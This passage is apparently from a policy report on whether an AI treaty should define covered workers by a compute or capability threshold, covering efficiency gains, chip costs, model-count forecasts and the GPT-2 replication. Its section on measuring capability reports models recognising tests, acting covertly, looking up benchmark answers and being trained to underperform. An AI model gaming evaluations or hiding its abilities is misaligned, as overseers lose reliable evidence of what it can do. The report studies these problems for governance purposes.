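This matters for g because a method of this kind lowers the compute needed for a fixed capability only once. Suppose a capability took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP with an LSTM. Switching to a Transformer would cut that by 352×, but would save nothing further after that. The advantage over the LSTM appears to keep growing only because developers train larger models, which reach higher capabilities. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger modern models gains about 63% a year in efficiency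 relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers.

The long trend from 2012 to 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed for a fixed K falls. But this doesn't account for Scher's results, because leading developers had probably adopted both of the big changes by 2023, and the compute needed for a given score kept falling afterward. The experiments also don't cover reinforcement learning or anything else developers have introduced since 2023.

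### Better data and distillation

Better training data is a likely cause of the recent fall. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains more of the fall than new algorithms do. Developers used to train on raw web text. They now filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and add synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. Ho finds the argument persuasive, partly because AI companies spend billions of dollars on data. He adds that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that need scale.

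In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training method and a public text dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on the different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the whole period, newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score by 12×, and newer methods cut it by 3.7×. Going from the oldest method and dataset to the newest cut it by about 1.57× a year.

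That is well below the 3× of the 2024 estimate, but there are good reasons to expect more in practice. The runs were tiny, the tests were easy, and the experiment left out synthetic data and post-training. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which can absorb poor text along with the good. If they are right, better data has the opposite effect from the Transformer and most helps the groups with the least compute, which are the ones a fixed compute threshold leaves out.

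Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may help such groups even more. Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. The saving looks so large partly because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model and leave out what was used to train the large one.

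A coverage rule can reasonably leave out the larger model's compute, because once that model exists, a group that wants to match it doesn't have to train it again. Imitation alone won't take a small model beyond the large one. But if a treaty fixes K at a level already reached, K falls within that limit, where distillation is most useful.

How much distillation adds to g is unknown, because developers rarely disclose whether they used it. Ho, Denain and colleagues' main analysis excluded models they knew to be distilled. Including them lowered the estimate from 6× to 5×, so distillation didn't visibly raise it. However, the main analysis probably still included some models that had learned from larger ones.

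### What happens to g if compute is capped

All the estimates come from a period in which developers trained ever larger models, a trend that an agreement like MIRI's would end. Drawing on work by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3× a year) from 2017 to 2025, as compute grew. If compute had been held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months (1.9× a year), and nearly all of that gain would have come from the Transformer. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs, such as the draft's 10^24 FLOP, would work better than MIRI assumed, which weakens MIRI's case for also restricting research.

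A cap might also slow discovery. Some methods look useful only in large runs, so researchers confined to small runs could overlook them.

There are three reasons not to rely on a slowdown. The first is that 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of the draft's cap. Forethought itself warns that different methods may become useful at different scales. If so, we can infer little from progress at 10^18 FLOP about what remains to be found near 10^24.

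A lasting limit on compute would also change what researchers work on. For years they were rewarded for methods that improved the largest training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under such a limit, they might instead develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

Finally, a cap on new training runs doesn't remove the models that already exist. Anyone with a copy of a strong public model could keep distilling it and using it to write training data. These methods don't require a training run above the cap, and they may account for much of the recent fall in the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if progress continued anyway, a single consumer graphics chip might one day be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

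For matching models that already exist, 10× a year is the most reasonable central figure at the time of signing. It is Ho's estimate, it is lower than both Scher's and the rate implied by Shah's forecast, and it is close to the median that Ho, Denain and colleagues found in their direct study of catch-up. Negotiators should also plan for 3× and 20×. After several years under a cap, the rate could drop to 2× or less, though this is a guess because no country has ever capped training compute. At 2× a year, it would take almost seven years before a 10^22 FLOP run could produce a capability that took 10^24 FLOP at signing.

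## Does a fixed compute threshold keep the covered workforce stable?

A fixed compute threshold is attractive mainly because it should keep the list of covered workers short. Better training methods don't directly lengthen that list, because they let a group do more with 10^24 FLOP without giving it any more FLOP. The pool N(C, t) grows when more groups can afford a run of C FLOP, or when those groups hire.

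Heim and Koessler (2024) draw a similar distinction for regulated companies in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Cheaper computation pushes more developers past a fixed threshold, but it doesn't change how risky a model trained with that much compute is. They suggest that the extra work for small developers and regulators could be a reason to raise the threshold, though society would then have to accept more risk.

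The covered workforce is unlikely to stay stable under a fixed compute threshold if anyone with money can buy or rent chips. Stability is more likely if governments track chips and ban large training runs.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

A group's largest possible run depends on its budget and on how much computation a dollar buys. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes 1.3×, because chips get faster by about 1.4× a year but also become more expensive. Epoch AI's newer figure is higher, at 1.49× a year since 2023. At these rates, a run of 10^24 FLOP that costs a million dollars today would cost between about $140,000 and $270,000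 in five years.

Budgets for the largest training runs have grown much faster than compute prices have fallen. In Epoch AI's central projection, the cost of the cluster used for the largest run triples each year, and the run gets about 13% longer. Because chips also get cheaper, Epoch AI expects the compute used in the largest run to grow about 4.6× a year. Few organisations can spend this much, and Pilz and colleagues note that the growth in spending is concentrated among the largest investors.

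A simple model shows what such growth does to the pool. Suppose every group's largest possible run grows by a factor h each year. A group that can manage C FLOP in year t could manage C/h^t at signing, so

N(C, t) = N(C/h^t, 0),

provided that no groups form, close or change size. If chip prices are the only thing that changes, h is about 1.4. After five years, the pool at 10^24 FLOP would consist of the groups that could manage about 2 × 10^23 at signing.

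If budgets also grow, h is higher. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If h is 2.5, the pool able to reach 10^24 five years after signing would be everyone who could reach about 10^22 at signing.

The rough head counts suggested the pool might grow by a factor of 2.4 to 3.7 for each tenfold cut in compute. If that guess is right, then over five years cheaper chips alone would roughly double the pool, while growth of 2.5× a year would make it 6 to 14 times larger.

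The second result is probably too high, because the largest companies are getting most of the new chips. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. When a company already over the threshold buys more chips, the number of groups over it doesn't rise. But several of the five rent out chips, so smaller groups can use more compute than they own.

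### Forecasts of models above a fixed line

No published forecast covers the number of people or groups above a compute line, but two cover the number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much computation developers would spend on training each year and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run each year, then used data since 2010 to estimate how many notable models developers would release and how their sizes would compare with the largest.

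| Forecast | Line | Date | Total models above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, conservative | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 61 |
| Epoch AI, median | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning expect each year to add more models than the one before. Epoch AI's median projection also accelerates, from about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026 to 30 at the start of 2027 and 80 at the start of 2028. By the end of 2028, its count would probably be near the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

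Epoch AI's three scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them compete near the top. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once the clusters already under construction are finished, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP still reaches 61, because the largest training runs exceed a fixed threshold by more each year.

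The counts so far fit the low end of Kumar and Manning's range better than the high end. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. The list contains no models released after mid-2025. The first was GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the pace during 2024 at roughly two a month. If that pace continued, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028, so the count could reach the low end of the range without accelerating. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months.

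Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's median forecast was ten such models by the start of 2026, and it isn't clear whether developers fell short. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024 and increasingly withheld training details. The low public count could therefore reflect a real slowdown or more secrecy.

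Neither forecast covers the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the compute used in the largest known training run. Data are less complete that far below the frontier. When Epoch AI published its forecast in May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. A forecast made the same way for 10^24 FLOP could be too low by a factor of four or more.

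### From models to people

The number of models is a poor guide to the number of covered workers, because the same team can train a second large model without adding any workers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models.

The number of developers over 10^25 FLOP still went from one to twelve in a little over two years. If the number of models per developer stayed the same, Kumar and Manning's 103 to 306 models would come from about 37 to 111 developers. These figures are probably too high, because established companies will keep releasing models, which will raise the number per developer. The independent experts who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI companies, assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would face its strictest duties. They warned that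 a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to narrow the scope.

N also includes groups that could carry out a large run but haven't. Epoch AI lists Microsoft among the companies with enough hardware for large-scale training, yet none of the 33 models is Microsoft's. A treaty that covers only groups with a past, current or planned run would not cover such a company until it planned one.

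The covered workforce would also grow even if no new developer crossed the threshold, because existing developers are hiring. Anthropic's staff grew roughly tenfold between the end of 2023 and the middle of 2026. If the rule also covers former staff, the total rises whenever someone leaves and is replaced. So without limits on chips or training, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not keep the covered workforce stable. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would be even less likely to, because a training run of that size costs about a tenth as much.

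### A line that rises with the largest run

A legislature could keep the number of covered models steady by raising the threshold as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning tested a frontier-relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no clear upward trend.

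Epoch AI's figures suggest that the number of models near the frontier may not stay stable. In the past, a typical year had only three notable models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. By 2030, the scenarios range from 3 to 56 such models, with a median of 11. The number depends on how many companies can stay close to the leader, which is hard to forecast.

Heim and Koessler discuss thresholds that move automatically in this way, and they think the EU's AI Act was meant to work similarly. The act covers models that match or exceed "the most advanced" ones, so they argue that its threshold of 10^25 would have to rise as the best models improve. They think regulators should be free to change even an automatic threshold as they learn which models are risky.

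The drawback is that models drop out of coverage without becoming any less capable. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at one-tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a compute estimate, 19 would fall below the threshold, including GPT-4. Seven of the twelve developers, including Mistral, ByteDance and Huawei, would have no model above it unless they have trained a larger one since.

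The line would also move quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, the line would pass 10^26 FLOP in about five months and 10^27 FLOP in less than two years.

A rule about people could reduce this problem by continuing to cover anyone whose training run exceeded the threshold at the time. It would still leave out newcomers who train models as large as those that first worried the negotiators. The newcomers would have better methods, so their models would probably be more capable than the earlier ones.

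A frontier-relative threshold makes even less sense under a halt. If nobody may train a larger model, the threshold stays at a tenth of the largest run before the agreement. If that run was Grok 4, the threshold would be fifty times the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24, so every lawful training run would be far below it.

### If an agreement caps runs and tracks chips

The case for a stable workforce is much stronger under the MIRI draft, which bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors all but the smallest clusters. As *The Closing Window* describes the plan, governments would also track chip production so that only monitored data centres receive new chips. A company could no longer join the covered pool just by raising money, because it would also need permission to use the hardware.

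In the model above, this keeps h close to 1. If the authorities let only forty groups carry out runs near the threshold, the number of groups stays at forty no matter how cheap chips become. But the stability comes from the limits on chips and permits, and the threshold only determines which groups those limits affect.

The level of the cap matters too. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals, by Miotti and by Aguirre, that ban training only above 10^27 FLOP and regulate it from 10^25. The 10^27 threshold is twice the compute of the largest known run, so many more groups could expand before they reached it. The number of people working on runs above 10^25 would depend on how many licences the regulator granted. Under the MIRI draft, runs need approval from 10^22, so if the treaty covers people from that level, their number would also depend on how many runs were approved.

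To keep the workforce near 10^24 stable, governments would have to find most existing chips. *The Closing Window* warns that smuggled chips may leave no financial or shipping records, and that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Some chips are probably in military data centres that no rival will be allowed to inspect. New chips should be easier to track because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones.

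For a fixed compute threshold to keep the covered workforce stable, small clusters would also have to be hard to combine. In distributed training, separate clusters work on one model over a network. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect violators to turn to this method if large runs are banned, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

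The draft leaves little margin here. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so four such clusters could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time. The hardware for all four cost about $2 million in 2025. The run would be illegal, but each cluster would be small enough to stay outside a monitored facility.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text a model produces, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train across several sites. Inspectors would need physical access to install and check these limits, so the method works for declared facilities but not for hidden clusters. *The Closing Window* adds options, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters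 and having internet providers search for suspicious traffic.

Finally, most countries with capable researchers would have to take part. Otherwise, groups could move to a country outside the agreement, where the pool would grow as it does now.

If all this held, the treaty could cover very few new people each year, though former staff would stay on the list. No government has tried such a system, so the evidence for stability is this reasoning and the fact that most AI chips are currently in relatively few large data centres.

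### What a run below the line can achieve

The risk from runs below the threshold can grow even if the list of covered workers stays the same. Methods and data improve, so a run of C FLOP in year t can match one that took C × g^t FLOP at signing. The table applies this to a run just under 10^24 FLOP. The last column assumes that the largest run before signing used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the best methods available at signing.

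| Catch-up rate (g) | Matches after one year | Matches after two years | Years to match the largest earlier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 |
| 10× | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 2.7 |
| 20× | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 |

If training efficiency improves 10× a year, people the treaty doesn't cover could within two years train a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP at signing, the threshold in California's SB 53. The number of covered workers might not change over that period.

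The table stops at the largest earlier run because g applies only to catching up with existing models. A cap might slow even the catching up. If g fell to 2×, it would take about nine years before a run under 10^24 could match the largest earlier one.

A frontier-relative threshold lets the capability of uncovered models rise even faster than a fixed threshold does. If the threshold rises 5× a year and g is 10×, the best uncovered model after one year matches one that would have needed 50 times the original threshold's compute at signing. Under a fixed threshold, the figure is 10 times.

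Negotiators could set a lower threshold at the start to allow for some of this. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about tenfold for future improvements in post-training, which they say can already improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the overall catch-up rate g, a tenfold margin lasts about two years if g is 3×, one year if it is 10× and nine months if it is 20×.

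Pilz and colleagues describe the same process in terms of money. An actor spends i dollars on compute. The price of hardware determines how many FLOP that buys, f_h(i), and the training method determines the resulting performance, f_a(f_h(i)). As chips and methods improve, the same spending buys better performance. They divide the consequences into two effects:

- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it.
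- **Performance effect:** a given amount of spending buys better performance, so every actor can reach a higher level than before.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, so many more people could afford to do it (the access effect). A company that still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better classifier than the 2017 one (the performance effect).

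Pilz and colleagues use the example of a large investor, a smaller company and an individual to illustrate how the two combine. The large investor reaches a new capability first, the smaller company reaches it later, and eventually the individual does too. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can match.

The two parts of their formula, cheaper hardware and better methods, affect a compute threshold differently. Cheaper hardware gives actors more FLOP, which can put them above a fixed threshold and bring them under the treaty. Better methods let actors do more with the same FLOP, so their capabilities grow without changing whether they are covered. An agreement that controls chips but fails to slow research would therefore stop hardware gains from pushing more actors over the threshold, while capabilities below it continued to grow.

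A cap on training would also remove much of the large investor's lead. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of a few big developers, which gives governments time to prepare before others catch up. Those developers can use their stronger models for defence, such as finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Under the draft, no company could train above 10^24 FLOP, however much it spent. Defenders could still use the larger models from before the agreement, but at a catch-up rate of 10× a year, that advantage would last less than three years.

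## How many more people does a fixed capability threshold bring in, and can it be applied?

Under a fixed capability threshold, covered workers come from a pool of N(C_K(t), t) people, where C_K(t) is the compute that capability K requires t years after signing. The pool grows as better methods and data lower C_K(t) and as groups gain compute. A fixed compute threshold brings in new people only as groups gain compute.

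The two effects multiply. If every group's largest possible run grows by a factor h each year, then

N(C_K(t), t) = N(C_K(0) / (g × h)^t, 0).

With g = 10 and h = 1.4, each year has the same effect on the pool as a fourteenfold cut in the compute that K requires.

### A worked example

Turning this into a number of people takes an assumption about how steeply N rises as runs get smaller. The simplest is a power law,

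N(C, 0) = N_0 × (C_0 / C)^a,

where N_0 is the number of people in groups able to carry out a run of C_0 FLOP at signing. The exponent a sets the steepness. At 0.3, the pool doubles for each tenfold fall in compute, and at 0.1 it grows by about a quarter. After t years, the pool for the capability threshold is N_0 × (g × h)^(a × t).

Suppose N_0 is 5,000, K takes 10^24 FLOP at signing, and the treaty covers everyone in the pool. The table shows the position three years after signing. It illustrates the formula and isn't a forecast.

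| Exponent (a) | Catch-up rate (g) | Compute K requires | People covered if groups' compute stays the same (h = 1) | People covered if it grows 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3× | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 13,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.3 | 10× | 10^21 FLOP | 40,000 | 54,000 |
| 0.3 | 20× | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 74,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 10× | 10^21 FLOP | 10,000 | 11,000 |

With an exponent of 0.3, a compute threshold fixed at 10^24 FLOP would cover 5,000 people in the first case and about 6,800 in the second, so nearly all the growth in the table comes from the catch-up rate, g. But the exponent matters as much as g, since cutting it from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the number of people covered more than cutting g from 10× to 3× does.

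The formula has no upper limit, so it can give figures larger than the number of people who can train a language model. The higher figures exceed the 70,000 people thought to attend top AI conferences, so it is safer to read them as "most of the field" than as head counts.

### What would settle the exponent

The exponent of 0.3 is an assumption. The earlier rough head counts, in which the pool grew 2.4 to 3.7 times for each tenfold cut in compute, imply a higher exponent, between about 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, the example with g at 10 and h at 1 would reach 79,000 people instead of 40,000.

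Model counts give another check on the exponent. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and at about the same date it knew of at least 324 above 10^23, 156 of them notable. The increase from 33 to 156 when the threshold falls by a factor of 100 implies an exponent of 0.34, and the increase from 33 to 324 implies 0.5.

The data that Kumar and Manning used suggest that a single exponent may not describe how the count grows as the threshold falls. They found that models ten times the size receive between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total. Each of those models also uses ten times as much compute, so every tenfold band of compute contains roughly the same number of models. If so, lowering the threshold one band at a time would raise the count by 100%, then 50%, then about 33%, and the exponent would fall from 0.3 to about 0.12 over those three steps. However, their dataset probably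 leaves out many small models.

The number of people may also scale differently from the number of models. If a group with a tenth of the compute has half the staff, the exponent for people is 0.3 lower than the exponent for groups, so 0.5 would become 0.2 and 0.34 would become almost zero. Both exponents in the table are therefore defensible, and a steeper one isn't ruled out.

Counting each group's chips and training staff would determine the exponent, as long as the count included groups at several levels of compute. Repeating the count a year later would show how much of the growth came from groups gaining compute, which would separate the effect of h from that of the exponent.

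### The reproduction of GPT-2

The capability of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has had almost eight years to spread since OpenAI announced it in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the trained model, the data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that some researchers already had the technical capacity to reproduce the results. The company hoped that withholding these materials would limit how many organisations did so at first and allow time for discussion.

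Withholding GPT-2 gained a few months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) mentions independent replications by a student at the Technical University of Munich, who decided not to publish, and by a group of students at Brown University, who published partly to show that replication was feasible. OpenAI released the full model nine months after announcing it, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the work.

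Two master's students with no experience of language modelling built the Brown model. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the students adapted the published code of a similar model, Grover, and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They tried several times to get details from OpenAI and failed, but their model still predicted text about as well as the original on most test sets. The training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided.

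By 2026 the price of matching GPT-2 had fallen sharply. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, maintains nanochat, a small public program for training language models. His target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a combined measure of 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes his figures for OpenAI's original run and for the nanochat run that beat GPT-2's score in January 2026. Later records appear in nanochat's *Leaderboard*.

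| Date | Who trained the model | Hardware and time | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | 32 Google TPU v3 chips for 168 hours | About $43,000 |
| August 2019 | Two master's students and colleagues at Brown | Google's cloud | About $50,000 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy | 8 H100s for 3.04 hours | About $73 |
| Early March 2026 | Karpathy, with a dataset another user found | 8 H100s for 2.02 hours | About $48 |
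| 9 March 2026 | Karpathy, with changes found by an automated research program | 8 H100s for 1.80 hours | About $43 |

The last cost is calculated from the same hourly rate of $24. The January run took 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.5% of the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) puts the whole procedure in one script, which also works on a single chip but takes eight times as long.

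The Brown students succeeded in the first round of copying because OpenAI had described its method and someone else had published usable code. Cheaper training played no part, since their run cost more than OpenAI's. The formula omits this route, so even with g and h both at 1, N can rise because people who already had access to the money or chips learn how to use them.

Suppose a treaty had fixed K at GPT-2's level in 2019. On the ability reading, it would at first have covered OpenAI and a few other groups. It would now cover anyone who can rent a machine for two hours and follow instructions. That probably includes most people with a basic technical knowledge of AI, who may number in the millions, though nobody has counted them. Interviewing them would be pointless, because GPT-2 turned out not to be dangerous. A treaty would choose a higher K, but a fixed K can still end up covering too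 many people for the list to be useful, even if the capability is dangerous.

The GPT-2 case is also evidence against extrapolating the fastest rates. Karpathy calculates that the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* he credits better chips, software, algorithms and data together, so the figure corresponds roughly to g × h, not to g alone. Had the cost fallen 10× a year, the run would now cost less than a cent. Karpathy thinks 2.5× is an underestimate, and a very small model gains little from methods that help large runs most. The case is weaker evidence about recent models, for which the measured rates are higher. It still makes a rate of 10× a year more believable over three years than over seven.

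### What could slow or speed the spread

Training a strong model takes skill as well as money and chips. Pilz and colleagues warn that a large run is a difficult engineering job that needs talented researchers. Much of these researchers' knowledge is tacit, learned by doing and never written down. This should keep N below the number of groups that could pay for a run, but the effect weakens over time as clusters that a small team can operate become able to reach K.

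Secrecy also slows catch-up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models. If outsiders don't learn the best methods, their catch-up rate is lower than the leaders'. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is specific to individual developers, and concluded that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. That analysis leaves out reasoning models and uses a limited set of benchmarks.

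The same paper also supports the opposite conclusion. Technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where developers use it to fit existing capabilities into smaller and cheaper models. Once the best models pass a fixed K, that threshold is below the frontier, so these are the gains that enlarge the pool.

Secrets also leak. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements can protect specific information but can't stop researchers from taking tacit expertise and general insights to their next employer. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. He suggests that if the leading groups kept their methods secret, everyone else would be limited to what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier.

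A delay of that length would shorten the list, but the list would still grow. If outsiders learned each method six months late, the treaty in the example with an exponent of 0.3, g at 10 and h at 1 would cover 28,000 people after three years instead of 40,000. It would reach 40,000 half a year later.

Shared data and open models have no such delay. The Brown students published their dataset, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023. A group that starts from someone else's dataset, code or trained model skips much of the work that once took rare skill. For a capability that open models already have, the obstacles probably delay other groups by months. The delay could be longer for a capability that only two or three secretive companies have reached,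 especially if it depends on methods that work only in large runs.

### Measuring the capability

Even a treaty that covered 40,000 people would need a way to tell whether each group had crossed the capability threshold, either by testing its models or by estimating what it is able to build.

Developers test a model's capabilities after training it, which may be too late for the most dangerous capabilities. *The Closing Window* points out that a model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. The parameters of the leading open models fit in about a terabyte of storage, so a developer who promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that no copy remained. MIRI adds that people might cross a capability threshold by accident, which is harder to do with a compute threshold.

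Developers forecast a model's performance before training using scaling laws, which relate training compute to how well a model predicts text. But a prediction score alone is weak evidence of whether a model can, for instance, help design a weapon. MIRI also notes that these laws rest on the assumption that methods and data quality stay fixed, while both are changing fast. Pilz and colleagues write that measured performance improves smoothly, but practical abilities may appear abruptly.

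Repeating the same training run can also produce different scores. In March 2026 Karpathy ran one training command seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven models fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. If K were fixed at that score, luck would determine whether the treaty covered a person using this method. Inspectors could average several runs, but each repeat of a 10^24 FLOP run costs about a million dollars.

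A more basic difficulty is that tests don't show the most a model could do. A high score can demonstrate an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way or didn't give the model the tools or further training it needed. Scher states that putting an upper bound on a model's capabilities is "not currently feasible". An inspector could therefore establish that a group had reached K, but could not currently confirm that a group was still below it.

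Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) also report in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models often recognise when they are being tested, and that this undermines the results if the models then behave differently in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes evidence that they do, from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models. The model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced the idea that it was being tested.

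That experiment concerned conduct, not ability, so it is only indirect evidence about capability scores. But a model's ability to recognize a test can distort those scores too. If a model identifies a benchmark and looks up the answers, as *The Evaluation Differential* describes, its score is too high. Under a treaty, a score that is too low would be more worrying. Companies now want their models to do well on tests, but a group that hoped to stay off the list could train its model to fail.

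A model may suspect it is being tested merely because the task is so dangerous that nobody would plausibly give it to an AI. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, the test remains a fair guide to the model's behaviour if the model would have the same suspicion when given that task in real use. This offers some reassurance about honest developers, but not about one who trains a model to hide what it can do.

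The alternative is to skip the tests and estimate whether a group *could* build a model with capability K. This estimate depends on g. In the worked example, the compute K requires after three years differs almost 300-fold between a g of 3 and a g of 20. A laboratory with a single eight-chip machine might fall on either side of the threshold, and its lawyers could find a credible estimate of g to support whichever answer they preferred.

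### The case for using capability anyway

A capability threshold is still closer to the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. If the compute needed to reproduce a dangerous capability fell as it did for GPT-2, a group could eventually reproduce it without coming near any training limit in the MIRI draft.

Evaluations also already have consequences. Li and colleagues call evaluation results a crucial component of current AI safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to have capability thresholds. So the claim that such thresholds can't work at all is too strong.

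MIRI observes that AI companies have begun saying they can't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. This practice suggests a way around the missing upper bound. A duty can begin when the developer can no longer rule a capability out, without anyone proving that the model has it. More groups would then be covered, because ruling a capability out is hard for everyone.

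But a company that applies its own framework has an easier task than a treaty inspector. It has full access to a finished model, it can repeat a doubtful test, and the resulting duties fall on the company. Under a rule about people, inspectors would have to use outside evidence to judge groups that may not have trained the model yet, and the result would affect individuals for years.

Scher proposes a more modest use of capability tests: detecting possible violations. If an agreement has frozen both compute and research, models shouldn't improve much, so an unexplained improvement would suggest that someone is breaking the rules. He treats such a result as a reason to investigate rather than proof. Inspectors would need access to the model, so the method can't find a wholly secret project. Current tests are good enough to prompt an investigation or trigger precautions inside a company, but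 they are too unreliable to decide by themselves who must report to inspectors.

### Covered through other people's progress

Suppose an engineer works in a university group that could manage a training run of 10^22 FLOP. If reaching K takes 10^24 FLOP at signing, the treaty doesn't cover the engineer. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, reaching K takes only 10^22 FLOP two years later, so the engineer is covered. The engineer's job, chips and research topic are the same, but researchers elsewhere have found ways to train models with less compute.

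A group can stay off a compute-based list by keeping its runs small. That doesn't work under the ability reading of the capability rule, which covers groups based on what they could do. To stay outside the rule, the engineer's group would have to give up enough chips each year to cut its largest possible run tenfold.

Most people would join the list this way. In the example with 40,000 people after three years, seven out of eight joined after the treaty was signed. About 20,000 of them joined in the third year alone, or 380 a week. The authority would have to find and inform them all, and finding them is difficult. OpenAI tried to contact groups that had replicated GPT-2 and reported that it was often unclear whom to approach in an organisation or how to discuss unreleased work.

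People who don't know whether the treaty covers them could face severe consequences. Scher's options for high-risk researchers include interviews, monitoring software on work devices and advance registration of research plans, and he thinks penalties for prohibited research could plausibly include prison. People can't register their plans if they don't know they have to. Legal systems generally hold that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they are punished for breaking it, and a threshold that depends on a disputed estimate of g makes that difficult.

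The "born secret" doctrine in the United States' Atomic Energy Act offers some precedent for restrictions that apply without anyone being told. It classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons by default, so no official has to mark it first. But a physicist can tell whether a paper is about bomb design, whereas the engineer can't tell from the content of the work whether the rest of the field has made K cheap enough.

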